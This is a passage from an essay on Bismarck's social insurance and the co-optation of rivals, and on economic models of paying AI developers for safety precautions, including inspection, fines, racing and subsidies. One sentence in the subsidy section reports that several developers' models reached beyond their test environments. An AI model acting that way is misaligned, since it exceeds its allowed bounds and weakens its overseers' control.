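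Kersting argues that the socialists defended their claim to the issue by becoming more reformist. The party was divided over this. Its moderates wanted to show voters practical results, while Bebel and Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, thought it would be good if some moderate candidates lost in 1884.

The best evidence for Kersting's argument comes from the mutual health funds, which workers could join instead of an official fund. These funds had to provide the same service, but employers did not contribute to them. If insurance cost 18 marks a year, a worker would have paid all 18 in a mutual fund but only 12 in an official one. Even so, about 800,000 workers, almost 20% of everyone insured, belonged to mutual funds in 1885, and the share held steady in the following years. The socialists organised more than 1,000 events to recruit members.

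The funds let the party take part in Bismarck's system while presenting its own version as better. The government saw this as a danger, and in November 1883 the Prussian interior minister, Robert von Puttkamer, told local authorities to prohibit events that promoted the funds. Bismarck suggested changing the law, but the government settled for stricter supervision, possibly on the advice of Theodor Lohmann, who doubted that the Reichstag would vote for a ban.

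The recruitment drive began before the 1884 election, so it could have contributed to the party's gains that year. Whether it did is unknown, because membership figures survive only for Prussia's 36 administrative districts, too few for Kersting to analyse. Some members may also have joined for reasons unrelated to socialism.

The party's deputies showed the same turn to reform in the dispute over steamship subsidies. Soon after the 1884 election, the government asked the Reichstag to subsidise shipping lines abroad. The subsidy was part of a colonial policy that the socialists rejected, but it was expected to bring work to shipyards with high unemployment. Of the 24 socialist deputies, 19 wanted to support it for the sake of the jobs, despite their objection to the policy. The dispute nearly split the party. In the end, the party agreed to vote for the subsidy only with amendments, which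 the other parties refused. But the dispute came after the party's first gains, so it cannot have caused them.

To test whether radicals were responsible for the party's growth instead, Kersting used the subscriber lists of *Der Sozialdemokrat*, an illegal newspaper that the party smuggled into Germany from Switzerland and later from London. The lists survive for 1887 to 1890 and show readers in 23% of Prussian constituencies. The insurance did not help the socialists more in those constituencies, and may have helped them less. Kersting concludes that the radical wing did not cause the growth.

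However, the newspaper is an imperfect guide to radicalism. *Political Participation and Representation in Non-Democracies* (Bielefeld, 2023) describes it as the paper that held the whole party together, and notes that every member had a duty to help distribute it. Its readership may therefore show where the party was well organised, whatever local members thought about revolution.

### Bans, censorship and expulsions

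Bismarck offered workers insurance while the police were closing their clubs, and the bans do not seem to have reduced the socialist vote either. The authorities had banned at least one socialist organisation in 30 of Prussia's 229 constituencies. A third of the banned organisations were social clubs, such as a singing club in Dortmund, and only about a quarter were openly political. Kersting found no fall in the socialist vote in these constituencies compared with the others, and by 1890 the party had gained about 4 percentage points more there. The insurance also appears to have helped the socialists slightly more where there had been a ban, though this result is weak. It is consistent with the idea that workers found it harder to trust a benefit from a government that had closed their club.

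Bielefeld studied censorship across all 397 constituencies in the empire. The socialist vote averaged 10.8%, and it was about 1.2 percentage points higher where the regional police had banned any publication since the previous election. She found no difference in seats or turnout. Her measure captures how active the regional police were more than what people could read, because a ban in one region applied throughout the empire. But police forces that banned more publications also imposed longer prison sentences, so the measure probably reflects how harshly they treated socialists.

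One obvious objection is that the police were most active where socialism was already spreading. Bielefeld allowed for the party's earlier vote, population size and the number of banned works published locally. She also found that constituencies with and without censorship had followed similar paths before 1878, moved apart while the law was in force and came closer together after it lapsed. This timing makes a backlash plausible, but the police may still have been responding to local changes she could not measure. Flügel, Haffert and Könneke reached a similar result in *The persistent electoral effects of the German Anti-Socialist Laws (1878-1890)*. Using more than 2,000 bans on associations and publications, they found that the socialist vote rose most where repression was heaviest.

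Berlin's police chief at the time also noticed the backlash, writing that the law itself gave the socialists "a valuable means of agitation". Bielefeld suggests that persecution strengthened supporters' loyalty, and that meeting under the cover of harmless clubs let socialists reach new people, who saw them as moderate reformers.

Expelling the party's leaders was more effective. *Authoritarian Repression and Electoral Opposition* (Thomson 2021) uses differences in when and how often the authorities expelled socialists from their home districts, and finds that the party lost votes after expulsions. But the effect shrank with each further expulsion and after the first election. Local parties became less hierarchical, so they depended less on any one leader. Thomson's result probably differs from those of Kersting and Bielefeld because an experienced organiser took longer to replace than a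 banned club, which could reopen as a card evening.

Thomson's finding raises the possibility that the socialists' gain in 1884 was only a recovery from earlier losses, but this is unlikely to explain Kersting's result. According to Red Saxony's *Expulsions under the Lesser State of Siege, by District, 1878–1890*, more than two fifths of all expulsions took place in 1880 and 1881, just before the election that Kersting uses as his baseline. For a recovery to explain his result, the socialists must have suffered unusually heavy losses by 1881 in constituencies with many newly insured workers. They would then have done relatively better there in 1877, before the anti-socialist law, but Kersting's estimate for that year is almost exactly zero.

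None of these comparisons shows what the anti-socialist law did to the party nationally. *Did Bismarck's Anti-Socialist Laws Work?*, a blog post on Econlib, uses a simple regression on Reichstag seats to estimate that the socialists were about 12 seats below their long-run trend while the law was in force. The estimate rests on the assumption that the party would otherwise have grown in a straight line from 1871, and it attributes to the law the effects of everything else that happened in those twelve years. It is too crude to overturn the district studies, but repression could still have slowed the party everywhere while helping it most where the police were harshest.

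Repression may also have caused some of the moderation that Kersting attributes to the insurance. Thomson found that ideological leadership passed to the Reichstag deputies, who were the socialists most interested in reform. Bismarck himself thought his offer had achieved little, and told a Bavarian diplomat that the insurance could not bind the workers to the state.

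## The socialist party after 1890, and other governments that tried co-optation

Bismarck lost office in March 1890, a few weeks after an election in which the socialists won more votes than any other party. Kersting counts their success among the main reasons for his fall. The anti-socialist law lapsed that autumn, but the insurance stayed, and the party grew legally for the next twenty-four years.

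The socialists took about 20% of the national vote in 1890, 27% in 1898 and 32% in 1903. In 1907, when the government campaigned on a colonial war, their share slipped to 29% and they lost nearly half their seats, although more people voted for them than in 1903. In 1912 they won almost 35% of the vote and 110 of the 397 seats, which made them the largest party in the Reichstag for the first time. They still fell short of a proportional share, about 138 seats, because nobody had redrawn the districts as workers moved to the cities.

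We don't know how much of this growth the insurance caused or held back. By the 1890s it covered most wage earners, so there were few uninsured workers to compare with insured ones. But if Bismarck's aim was to stop workers from voting socialist, his failure was even clearer by 1912 than it had been by 1890.

Bismarck's successors had meanwhile offered workers more concessions. In 1890 the emperor, Wilhelm II, promised workers better protection, and the Reichstag created labour courts with equal numbers of employers and workers. A law of 1891 banned most Sunday work in industry, which the socialists had demanded at Gotha and Bismarck had refused. The socialist vote rose again in 1893, and the emperor lost patience. His governments proposed new repressive laws in 1894 and 1899, but the Reichstag rejected both. Workers therefore had the benefits without the ban, although police harassment continued,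 and they still voted socialist in growing numbers. The ban cannot be the only reason the insurance failed to win them over.

### Socialists in the insurance offices

The party soon changed its attitude to the insurance it had voted against. In the first half of its Erfurt programme of 1891, it described capitalism as heading for ever larger crises. In the second half, it asked the empire to take over all workers' insurance and give workers a decisive part in running it.

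Workers paid two thirds of the contributions to the local sickness insurance funds, so they elected two thirds of the representatives, who in turn chose the board. Socialist trade unions put up candidates, who often won. An 1892 amendment made the mutual health funds less attractive, and many of the activists who had run them moved into the official funds.

By 1914 tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in the insurance funds, labour courts, labour exchanges and other public welfare bodies, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (1991). Hundreds of workers had also become "friendly visitors", who called on poor families on behalf of municipal relief, work traditionally done by the middle class. The article argues from these posts against the usual view that German workers were shut out of the state, which it attributes to historians' too narrow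 focus on national parliamentary politics.

This was co-optation of leaders in Selznick's sense, but Bismarck had hardly planned it. Socialists entered public administration through the self-governing funds that his adviser Lohmann preferred. A metalworker who had organised illegal meetings in 1885 could by 1905 sit on a fund's board and argue with employers about doctors' fees.

Contemporaries disagreed about whether the state had co-opted the socialists through the sickness funds or the socialists had taken over the funds. Critics complained that the party used the funds to provide jobs for its agitators. The best-known attack was Wilhelm Möller's 1910 book, whose title translates as "The Rule of Social Democracy in German Sickness Insurance". In 1911 a new insurance code required the chairman of a local fund to win separate majorities among the employers' and the workers' representatives.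 The government would have had little reason to make that change if it believed it had co-opted the socialists in the funds.

The posts also carried less power than one would expect from their number. Employers still ran accident insurance, and workers had little influence over how officials enforced labour law. In 1905 Bavarian factory inspectors recorded 2,396 violations of the rules on school attendance and youth employment, but the courts convicted only 117 employers and gave them minimal fines.

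### Integration or a separate world

The historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler nevertheless considered the insurance a success because he thought it integrated the working class into the new nation state. Thomas Nipperdey and Gerhard A. Ritter took a similar view of its long-run effects. Nipperdey saw workers' role in running the insurance as evidence of closer ties to the state. Kersting points out that this verdict concerns the socialist party's radicalism, not its votes.

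The sociologist Guenther Roth gave a bleaker account in *The Social Democrats in Imperial Germany* (1963), which he summed up as "negative integration". The empire let a hostile mass movement exist but kept it away from power. Workers in the movement set up their own newspapers, choirs, libraries and sports clubs, which gave them a settled place in a society they officially condemned. The movement thus helped stabilise the empire without being reconciled to it.

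Wehler and Roth can both explain why the party talked about revolution but did not attempt one. Wehler argues that workers wanted to keep what the state had given them, while Roth argues that an uprising would have endangered what they had built themselves, for which the state deserved little credit. The insurance posts fit Wehler's account better, since people who help run public institutions are not living apart from the rest of society. But a seat on a sickness fund's board gave socialists no say over the army, the budget or the choice of chancellor, and they remained as excluded from those decisions as Roth claimed.

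Ritter and Nipperdey also had doubts. Ritter stressed how little the insurance redistributed, and Nipperdey stressed that political divisions between the classes persisted. Socialists also had other reasons to become more cautious. Real wages rose, and by 1913 the socialist unions had about 2.5 million members, along with strike funds and wage agreements that they did not want to lose. The party's official doctrine changed much less than its practice, and in 1903 its congress voted 288 to 11 to condemn the revisionists, who wanted to give up the theory of revolution.

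Wehler's most concrete evidence is the party's conduct in 1914. On 4 August the socialist deputies voted unanimously for war loans, having decided by 78 to 14 in a private meeting the day before. The vote shows that most of them by then thought of Germany as a country they should defend, but it is much weaker evidence that the insurance had changed their minds. The French socialists also supported their government, though France had no compulsory sickness insurance. The German deputies had more immediate reasons, because they saw the war as a defence against Russia, whose tsar they detested, and feared that a refusal would bring back the ban and destroy their unions and newspapers. That fear fits Roth's account at least as well as Wehler's.

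Their loyalty also had limits. Opponents of the war formed a separate party in 1917, and in November 1918 a revolution of sailors, soldiers and workers ended the monarchy. The Social Democrats' leaders took over the government and pursued elections instead of a workers' state. Wehler's defenders can fairly cite this as proof of how moderate the party had become. But Bismarck had meant the insurance to protect the monarchy, and it could not do that after four years of war and defeat.

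### Promises that outlast the threat

German workers might have accepted the benefits and still distrusted the government because they doubted it would stay generous once it stopped being afraid. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built a theory around this doubt. They asked why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote when they could have offered them money and kept power. They answered that benefits paid today do not ensure benefits tomorrow, which economists call a commitment problem.

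A simplified version of the argument shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the elite pays a yearly benefit T only when workers can threaten a revolt. Workers can do so this year, and in any later year with probability q. They value next year's benefit at a fraction β of the same benefit today. The promise is then worth

T × [1 + βq / (1 − β)]

to them, while a benefit they could count on every year would be worth T / (1 − β). If q is one in five and β is 0.9, the promise is worth 2.8 years of benefits and the reliable benefit is worth ten. Workers who think a revolt would bring them the equivalent of five years of benefits will reject the first offer and accept the second, although the yearly payment is the same. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite makes its offer reliable by extending the vote, because people who want the benefits then help to decide whether they continue.

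Bismarck could not use the Reichstag vote in this way, because working men already had it. A larger concession would have been to let the Reichstag choose the government, or to reform elections in Prussia. Prussia divided voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and gave the few rich voters in the first class as much total weight as the many poor voters in the third. Landed elites blocked reform of this system, which lasted until 1918.

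Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, dispute the idea that only political power can make a promise credible. They argue that a social programme is hard for a government to withdraw once it is running. Much of the cost comes at the start, when the state hires staff and sets up offices, so closing the programme saves less than never opening it would have. A cut also gives the regime's opponents a shared grievance to organise around. A promise of a future programme has neither effect. German social insurance, for example, outlasted Bismarck, the socialists' opposition and the empire.

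The two political scientists had applied this idea to autocracies in a 2018 study of old-age pensions. They argued that autocrats use pensions to direct money to groups whose loyalty they need, which helps their regimes survive. Review of Democracy's *Authoritarian Welfare States* (2026) places the study in a growing literature on welfare as a tool of political survival. In that literature, Mares and Carnes describe regimes that buy the loyalty of key constituencies with targeted benefits, and Zheng finds that single-party regimes are especially likely to expand welfare because they depend on broader coalitions.

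An association between pensions and regime survival is hard to interpret, however. A regime needs competent officials and some confidence in its future to run a pension system, and both would help it last even if pensioners felt no gratitude. The theory also mostly concerns groups a regime already relies on. Bismarck was trying to win over people who voted for his enemies, which is probably harder.

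### Concessions after the Bolshevik revolution

Norway after 1917 is a closer parallel to Bismarck's Germany, because its elites made concessions to a labour movement they feared. Radicals took control of the Norwegian Labour Party in 1918, and the next year it joined the Comintern, which the Bolsheviks had founded in Moscow to spread revolution abroad. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister said people were expecting "the hardest of civil wars" and outlined who should take over if a coup removed the government.

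Norway's parliament voted down an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915, then passed one unanimously in 1919. Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* quotes the head of the main employers' federation admitting that it would have to abandon "some of our old principles". Politicians were just as open about their motives for changing the electoral system, under which the Labour Party had won 18 seats when its votes would have justified 41. The leading Conservative Fredrik Stang wrote that the choice was between electoral reform and "revolution and civil war". Norway adopted proportional representation in 1919.

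When the fear faded, around 1923, the eight-hour day and the new electoral system survived, but plans to bring companies into social ownership, which had not got beyond discussion, disappeared. Rasmussen and Knutsen found that reforms already in force generally lasted, while those that the elites had only promised were never carried out. Acemoglu and Robinson were therefore right that promises lose their value when the threat fades, but a law in operation was harder to abandon than their theory implies.

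The electoral reform also gave moderates in the Labour Party evidence that their patience had brought results. Even the radical leader Martin Tranmæl admitted that the party's success in the 1921 election had revived workers' interest in parliament. Germany's anti-socialist law, by contrast, had punished reformers along with revolutionaries.

Norway is a strong case because its politicians and employers left unusually clear statements of why they gave way. But Rasmussen and Knutsen chose it partly because they could read the archives and partly because they expected fear of revolution to be high there, so it cannot show how common such behaviour was. To find out, they compared countries across the world. They counted a country's elites as having reason to be afraid if Leon Trotsky had invited any of its parties or unions to the Comintern's founding meeting. The invitations went only to groups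 the Bolsheviks considered truly radical.

Among 87 countries in 1919, the legal working week was 10.8 hours shorter in those with an invitation than in those without. The average gap had grown from three hours in 1916, before the Russian revolution, to twelve in 1919. A second comparison, which followed 105 countries until 1925, again gave a gap of 10.8 hours after adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. The effect vanished when Rasmussen and Knutsen repeated the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in various earlier years, which suggests that the invited countries had not already been cutting hours faster than the others.

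The 10.8 hours partly reflect how they measured the working week. They assigned 72 hours to any country without a legal limit, so a country's first eight-hour law could count as a cut of 24 hours even if its factory workers already worked fewer hours than that. Their results held under other assumptions. They also found that invited countries were about 40 percentage points more likely to pass a law cutting hours in 1919, a figure that does not depend on the size of the cut.

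A more serious difficulty is that much else changed in 1919. Soldiers were coming home, socialists were entering governments, and the new International Labour Organization was campaigning for a 48-hour week. When Rasmussen and Knutsen controlled for such explanations one at a time, the estimate stayed between about 9 and 13 hours. But most of the invitations went to Europe. When they controlled for any Europe-wide change after 1919 and for lasting differences between countries, they no longer found a statistically significant effect outside Europe. Fear of revolution very likely contributed to the reforms in Europe, but the evidence for the rest of the world is thin.

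These estimates all measure what frightened elites conceded, and they do not show that the concessions prevented a revolution. No lasting communist regime appeared outside Russia in those years, whether or not a country had shortened its working week, and governments were also using the police against radicals. The concessions did not eliminate the radical opposition either. Invited countries still had a working week three to five hours shorter in 1989, which Rasmussen and Knutsen attribute partly to continued pressure from the communist parties founded there after 1919.

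### Money, influence and the risk of capture

A ruler who wants to buy off a rival can offer money or a say over policy. *Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion Under Dictatorships* (Gandhi and Przeworski, 2006) models this choice for a dictator who may need other people to cooperate, because otherwise the economy produces little for him to take, and may need them not to rebel. In the model, a dictator who needs more cooperation gives more influence over policy and less money, while one who faces a greater threat of rebellion gives more of both.

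By this reasoning, Bismarck should have offered benefits and influence together, because he feared the socialists more than he needed them. He offered workers benefits but almost no influence at the national level. A government dealing with AI developers is closer to the first case, since it mainly wants their help. If the model applies to elected governments as well as dictators, such a government would get more help by giving developers a voice in writing the rules than by subsidizing them. That is a large assumption.

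Gandhi and Przeworski tested their predictions on every dictatorship between 1946 and 1996. They assumed that concessions on policy require a legislature and parties, so they used these institutions as a sign that a dictator was sharing influence. But many dictators have kept parliaments that decided nothing. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) criticises the assumption that a seat is valuable because it brings influence over policy, and argues that sharing power under a dictatorship is harder than such theories imply. The Reichstag illustrates the problem, because the socialists were its largest party in 1912 but the emperor still chose the chancellor.

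Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions such as legislatures help a ruler and his allies trust each other, but only while the allies could credibly rebel, and that the ruler abandons the institutions if the balance of power shifts far enough towards him. A rival who gives up the means of resistance in exchange for a seat may therefore lose the seat as well. This helps explain why the German socialists held on so tightly to their own unions, newspapers and funds after they began to sit on public boards.

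Real influence creates the opposite danger, that it can make the rival stronger. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect and gives the example of medieval kings who rewarded their supporters with land. The grants were credible because they were permanent, which solved the commitment problem, but they also created a hereditary nobility with wealth and armies that the crown could not control. For centuries the kings of France were weaker than their most powerful dukes.

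Selznick found a peaceful version of this danger in the Tennessee Valley Authority, the case from which he drew his definition of co-optation. The United States Congress created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region that covered parts of seven states. Established institutions there could have turned farmers and politicians against the new federal agency, so its leaders worked through those institutions and called this a "grass-roots" policy. They handed most of their farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose agents already advised farmers in every county and had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers.

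The colleges and their allies defended the Authority in Washington, which helped it continue its electricity programme despite that programme's many enemies. But the people who ran its farm programme were loyal to the colleges, and over time they became a powerful bloc inside the agency. They opposed other federal bodies that wanted to work in the valley, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. They also helped reverse a policy of buying a wide strip of land around the new reservoirs for public use, so private owners could profit from land that public spending had made more valuable. Black farmers received little from the farm programme.

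Selznick called this informal co-optation, because the organisation gives way to people with real power. Formal co-optation shares responsibility but not power. The Authority practised it with the local farmers' associations it set up to help distribute fertiliser, and they had little effect on its aims. The colleges changed its aims because it could not run its farm programme without them. A government that asked AI developers to design its safety tests would risk having its aims changed in the same way, since it would rely on their expertise much as the Authority relied on the county agents.

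Nobody knows whether the Authority could have survived without this bargain or by conceding less. Selznick studied the agency from the inside and could trace how particular decisions changed, but he had only one agency to study.

### When co-optation tends to work

The programmes that lasted, in Germany and Norway, were already running and would have been hard to dismantle, which made the offer believable. The German insurance did not win workers' loyalty, however, because benefits did not depend on how they voted. A bargain is more likely to work if the giver can withhold the benefit from recipients who break it, but recipients must also trust that they will keep the benefit as long as they cooperate. Each requirement makes the other harder to meet, and Bismarck's insurance met only the second.

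Co-optation also seems to work better on a divided rival. Norway's electoral reform helped the Labour Party's moderates because they could present it as a result of their own methods. Bismarck gave the German moderates no such victory while in office. The posts that later drew socialists into public administration were mostly a by-product of how the sickness funds chose their boards. If the rival has skills that the giver lacks, as the agricultural colleges did, the giver needs another source of expertise or it will end up serving the rival's aims.

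These conditions come from a handful of histories, so it would be easy to see too much of a pattern in them. Historians remember the concessions that preceded a famous revolution, or a famous escape from one, and write less about minor bargains that quietly worked. Comparing many countries corrects for this but introduces another bias. Governments concede most when they are most frightened, so the countries that concede most may also be the most likely to have a revolution, which would make co-optation look less effective than it is. If only secure and well-run governments can afford generous programmes, co-optation will look more effective than it is. Without knowing which bias is larger, nobody can tell how much a concession helped from whether the government that made it survived.

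The cross-country studies also measure outcomes such as the length of the working week, the presence of a legislature or the survival of a regime. None measures whether a rival who accepted a benefit then did something specific in return, such as submitting to an inspection or delaying a project, and Bismarck never asked the socialists for anything that specific.

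## Economic models of paying AI developers for safety

Unlike Bismarck, a government that pays an AI developer for a specific precaution can stop paying if the developer does not deliver. But officials must be able to check that the developer has taken the precaution, and the payment must be large enough to matter to a very rich company. Economists have modelled both problems, as well as races between several developers. None of these models uses data from real bargains with developers, so their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

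### A simple bargain

Suppose a government offers a developer a benefit worth b in return for safety work that costs g. The cost includes staff, computing power and any business the developer loses through delay. The benefit is net of the developer's own expenses, so a contract is worth less to the developer than the government pays for it. If the developer signs but skips the work, inspectors catch it with probability q. If caught, the developer loses the benefit and pays a fine F.

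The developer can refuse and gain nothing, sign and do the work for a gain of b − g, or sign and cheat. If it cheats, it keeps b with probability 1 − q and pays F with probability q, for an average gain of (1 − q)b − qF.

The deal is worth signing honestly only if the benefit covers the cost:

b ≥ g

It is worth keeping only if honest work also beats cheating, so b − g must be at least (1 − q)b − qF. Cancelling b from both sides and rearranging gives

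q(b + F) ≥ g

In other words, a cheat must expect to lose at least as much as it saves.

In an invented example, the work costs $1 billion, the benefit is $200 million, and inspectors catch half of all cheats. Honest work would leave the developer $800 million worse off, so it will not do the work voluntarily. If there is no fine, it signs and cheats, because it has an even chance of keeping the $200 million and otherwise loses nothing, for an average gain of $100 million. Each dollar of fine reduces that gain by 50 cents, so the developer refuses to sign once the fine exceeds $200 million.

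In this example, no fine can make the developer do the work. The fine only affects whether the government receives a false promise or an open refusal. The refusal is better because officials then know they have bought nothing. A small fine can even look like a price for permission. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the same risk among the arguments against AI taxes, that firms may treat a tax as a fee instead of a reason to behave differently.

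If the government raised the benefit to $1 billion, it would still need a fine of $1 billion to prevent cheating. Without a fine, it would have to offer $2 billion for $1 billion of work, because the developer must stand to lose enough if inspectors catch it cheating. If inspectors caught only one cheating developer in ten, the government would have to offer $10 billion. Good inspection can therefore save far more public money than it costs.

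The government also has to be able to collect the fine. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay what a court might order, though it notes that it can be hard to prove what caused some kinds of AI harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests that developers could pay a deposit, which the government would return with interest if their model had caused no safety problems after a set period. The government would then already hold the money for the fine. But a refund that depends on outcomes also rewards luck, since a careless developer may get through the period without an accident.

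### What compulsion changes

Now suppose the government can make refusal costly too, for instance by denying a licence. If refusal costs the developer R, signing honestly beats refusing when

b + R ≥ g

The condition for keeping the deal does not change. With the same invented numbers, R must be at least $800 million and the fine at least $1.8 billion. The table gives the developer's average gain or loss in millions of dollars.

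| | No penalties | Fine of 300 | Refusal penalty of 900, fine of 300 | Refusal penalty of 900, fine of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | −900 | −900 |
| Sign and do the work | −800 | −800 | −800 | −800 |
| Sign and cheat | +100 | −50 | −50 | −900 |
| **Best choice** | Cheat | Refuse | Cheat | Do the work |

The third case shows the risk of passing strict laws but inspecting badly. The developer signs to avoid the penalty for refusal, but can then cheat because the fine is weak. Governments therefore still need inspection when they make safety agreements compulsory. Compulsion mainly shifts $800 million of the cost to shareholders from taxpayers, who would have had to cover it in a voluntary deal.

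The benefit still helps a little, because each dollar of it reduces both the refusal penalty and the fine that the government needs by a dollar. Without the benefit, the penalty would have to be $1 billion and the fine $2 billion. A modest contract can make a rule easier to accept, but it cannot replace the rule when the work costs five times what the contract is worth.

Compulsion also has a limit, because a developer that can move abroad will leave if the penalty exceeds the cost of moving. In a voluntary deal, the developer must trust the government to keep paying, the same commitment problem that German workers faced.

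### What a delay costs when others are racing

The bargain treats g as fixed, but the cost of some precautions, such as delaying a model, depends on what competitors do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that compete for one commercial prize while each adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. In Gan's baseline, a one-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08.

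Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, another invented figure, and three evenly matched developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning it. If only one of them waits a month, its chance falls to about 31.7%, which costs it about $1.6 billion in expected winnings. If all three wait, their chances stay the same, but each developer's expected $33 billion arrives a month later. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, that delay costs each of them about $83 million. On these numbers, a government could compensate all three for about $250 million, much less than the $1.6 billion it would take to compensate one for waiting alone.

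Such a deal is harder to keep than to sign, because a developer that secretly carried on while the others waited would gain nearly $1.8 billion. If inspectors had an even chance of catching it, the benefit and the fine together would have to be worth about $3.5 billion to deter cheating. The joint deal is also cheap only if no developer outside it, such as one in another country, can win the prize in the meantime.

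Gan's simulations show another way a government could get less than it pays for. In the baseline, each developer uses 50% of its computing power for research into more capable models and 5% for safety, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%, an illustrative figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If every developer has to use 25% for safety, the developers also raise the share for capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4.1%.

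Part of this contrast comes from Gan's unrealistic assumption that developers earn nothing from customers during the race. They therefore lose nothing by no longer serving them, and at 25% safety and 75% research they have no computing power left for customers. A real developer needs revenue from customers and would probably speed up less. Even so, a contract that covers only safety work leaves the developer free to go faster, and Gan concludes for the same reason that the Joint Commitment will not slow the race.

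Developers may sometimes slow down without payment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. They compare two simple strategies, racing and holding back. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only holding back is stable when it is high. In between, either can persist, so a government might need only to help the firms move from racing to holding back. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Inspection would therefore help developers trust one another as well as help the government enforce its contract.

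### Which developer to subsidise

A government could also make computing power cheaper and hope that developers spend some of the savings on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined when this would work. Each firm in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning the race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. If Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts it spends on each, then

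performance: p = B × Xₚᵝ

safety: s = A × Xₛᵅ ÷ pᶿ

A and B measure how productive the firm is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves the results. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. The variable s is the odds of avoiding disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding it.

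A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the firms' performance. Each firm weighs the prize against the loss from a disaster and the price of computing power. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model's equations algebraically, so they used a computer. The program starts with a guess at every firm's spending, then repeatedly calculates each firm's best response to the others until no firm's spending changes. At that point no firm can gain by changing its plan alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Jensen and colleagues checked each of their claims at many chosen parameter values but did not prove them in general.

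When the firms are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each firm buys four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. The extra safety spending doubles each firm's odds of avoiding disaster, and performance also doubles. If θ is 2, the doubled performance divides those odds by four, so the net effect is to halve them. Two firms that each had a 75% chance of avoiding disaster would now have a 60% chance each, and the chance that both avoid it would fall from 56% to 36%. If θ were 0.5, the same expansion would improve each firm's odds by about 40%. A general subsidy is therefore dangerous if capable systems are much harder to make safe, which is also when a government would most want to act.

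A large enough subsidy to a single firm can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. The other firms fall so far behind that the favoured one no longer needs to hurry and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. But a smaller subsidy can increase the danger. In practice, the government would be creating a monopoly and relying on it to be cautious. The result also assumes that the winner's prize is fixed. A firm that valued faster progress for its own sake might keep hurrying even without competitors.

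If one firm turns computing power into performance better than its rival, the best choice again depends on θ. When capable systems are much harder to make safe, subsidising the stronger firm is usually better, because a wider gap relieves the pressure on it. When safety is easier, the wider gap does more harm by pushing the weaker firm to cut corners, so subsidising the weaker firm can be better. In one comparison, subsidising neither firm was safest at the highest values of θ.

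Jensen and colleagues also found that when firms differ in caution, subsidising the more careful one is better than subsidising its rival if the rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve. But they warn that subsidising a firm that is only slightly more careful often reduces safety, because the rival responds to its stronger competitor by spending less on safety, and the careful firm may not make up the difference. Their results for this case compare a subsidy for one firm with the same subsidy for the other, so they are better evidence about which firm to subsidise than about whether to subsidise either.

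Even the advice to support a much more careful firm holds only if just the winner of the race can cause a disaster. It seems more realistic to assume that every firm can cause one, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that firms cut corners when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in an experiment have much less at stake than a company's managers, but the behaviour is what Jensen and colleagues' model would predict.

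Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also warn against general support. In their model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence but can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on market size.

All these warnings apply to subsidies that a firm may spend as it likes. Jensen and colleagues leave for later work the case of a firm that promises a certain level of safety in return for cheaper computing power. Such a deal could avoid some of the harm, but only if the government can check that the firm keeps its promise, which again depends on q.

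### When customers want safety

Developers compete on safety as well as speed if their customers suffer when a model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. A travel agency, for example, might use the language model in a chatbot and lose business if the chatbot gives bad legal advice. These firms pay for some safety training, and competition pushes them to spend more than would maximise the industry's profits. The language model's provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the value of its safety work to these firms.

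Tsoy finds that minimum standards, audits and fines usually raise safety investment, do not reduce it, and cost the government little. But they reduce profits, and a standard that is too strict can make the provider leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but the public pays for them.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety training. The provider's work supplies 60, and the agency adds the other 40. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 90, the agency adds only 10, and the total is still 100. The government has paid for work the agency would otherwise have done, so here it should subsidise the agencies instead. A subsidy to the provider raises the total only if the provider already supplies everything the agencies want.

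Tsoy's results are more encouraging than those of Jensen and colleagues largely because Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful and that perfect enforcement prevents cheating. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures, such as toxic or misleading answers. The economic model is plausible for those failures because customers notice them and can switch to another developer. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

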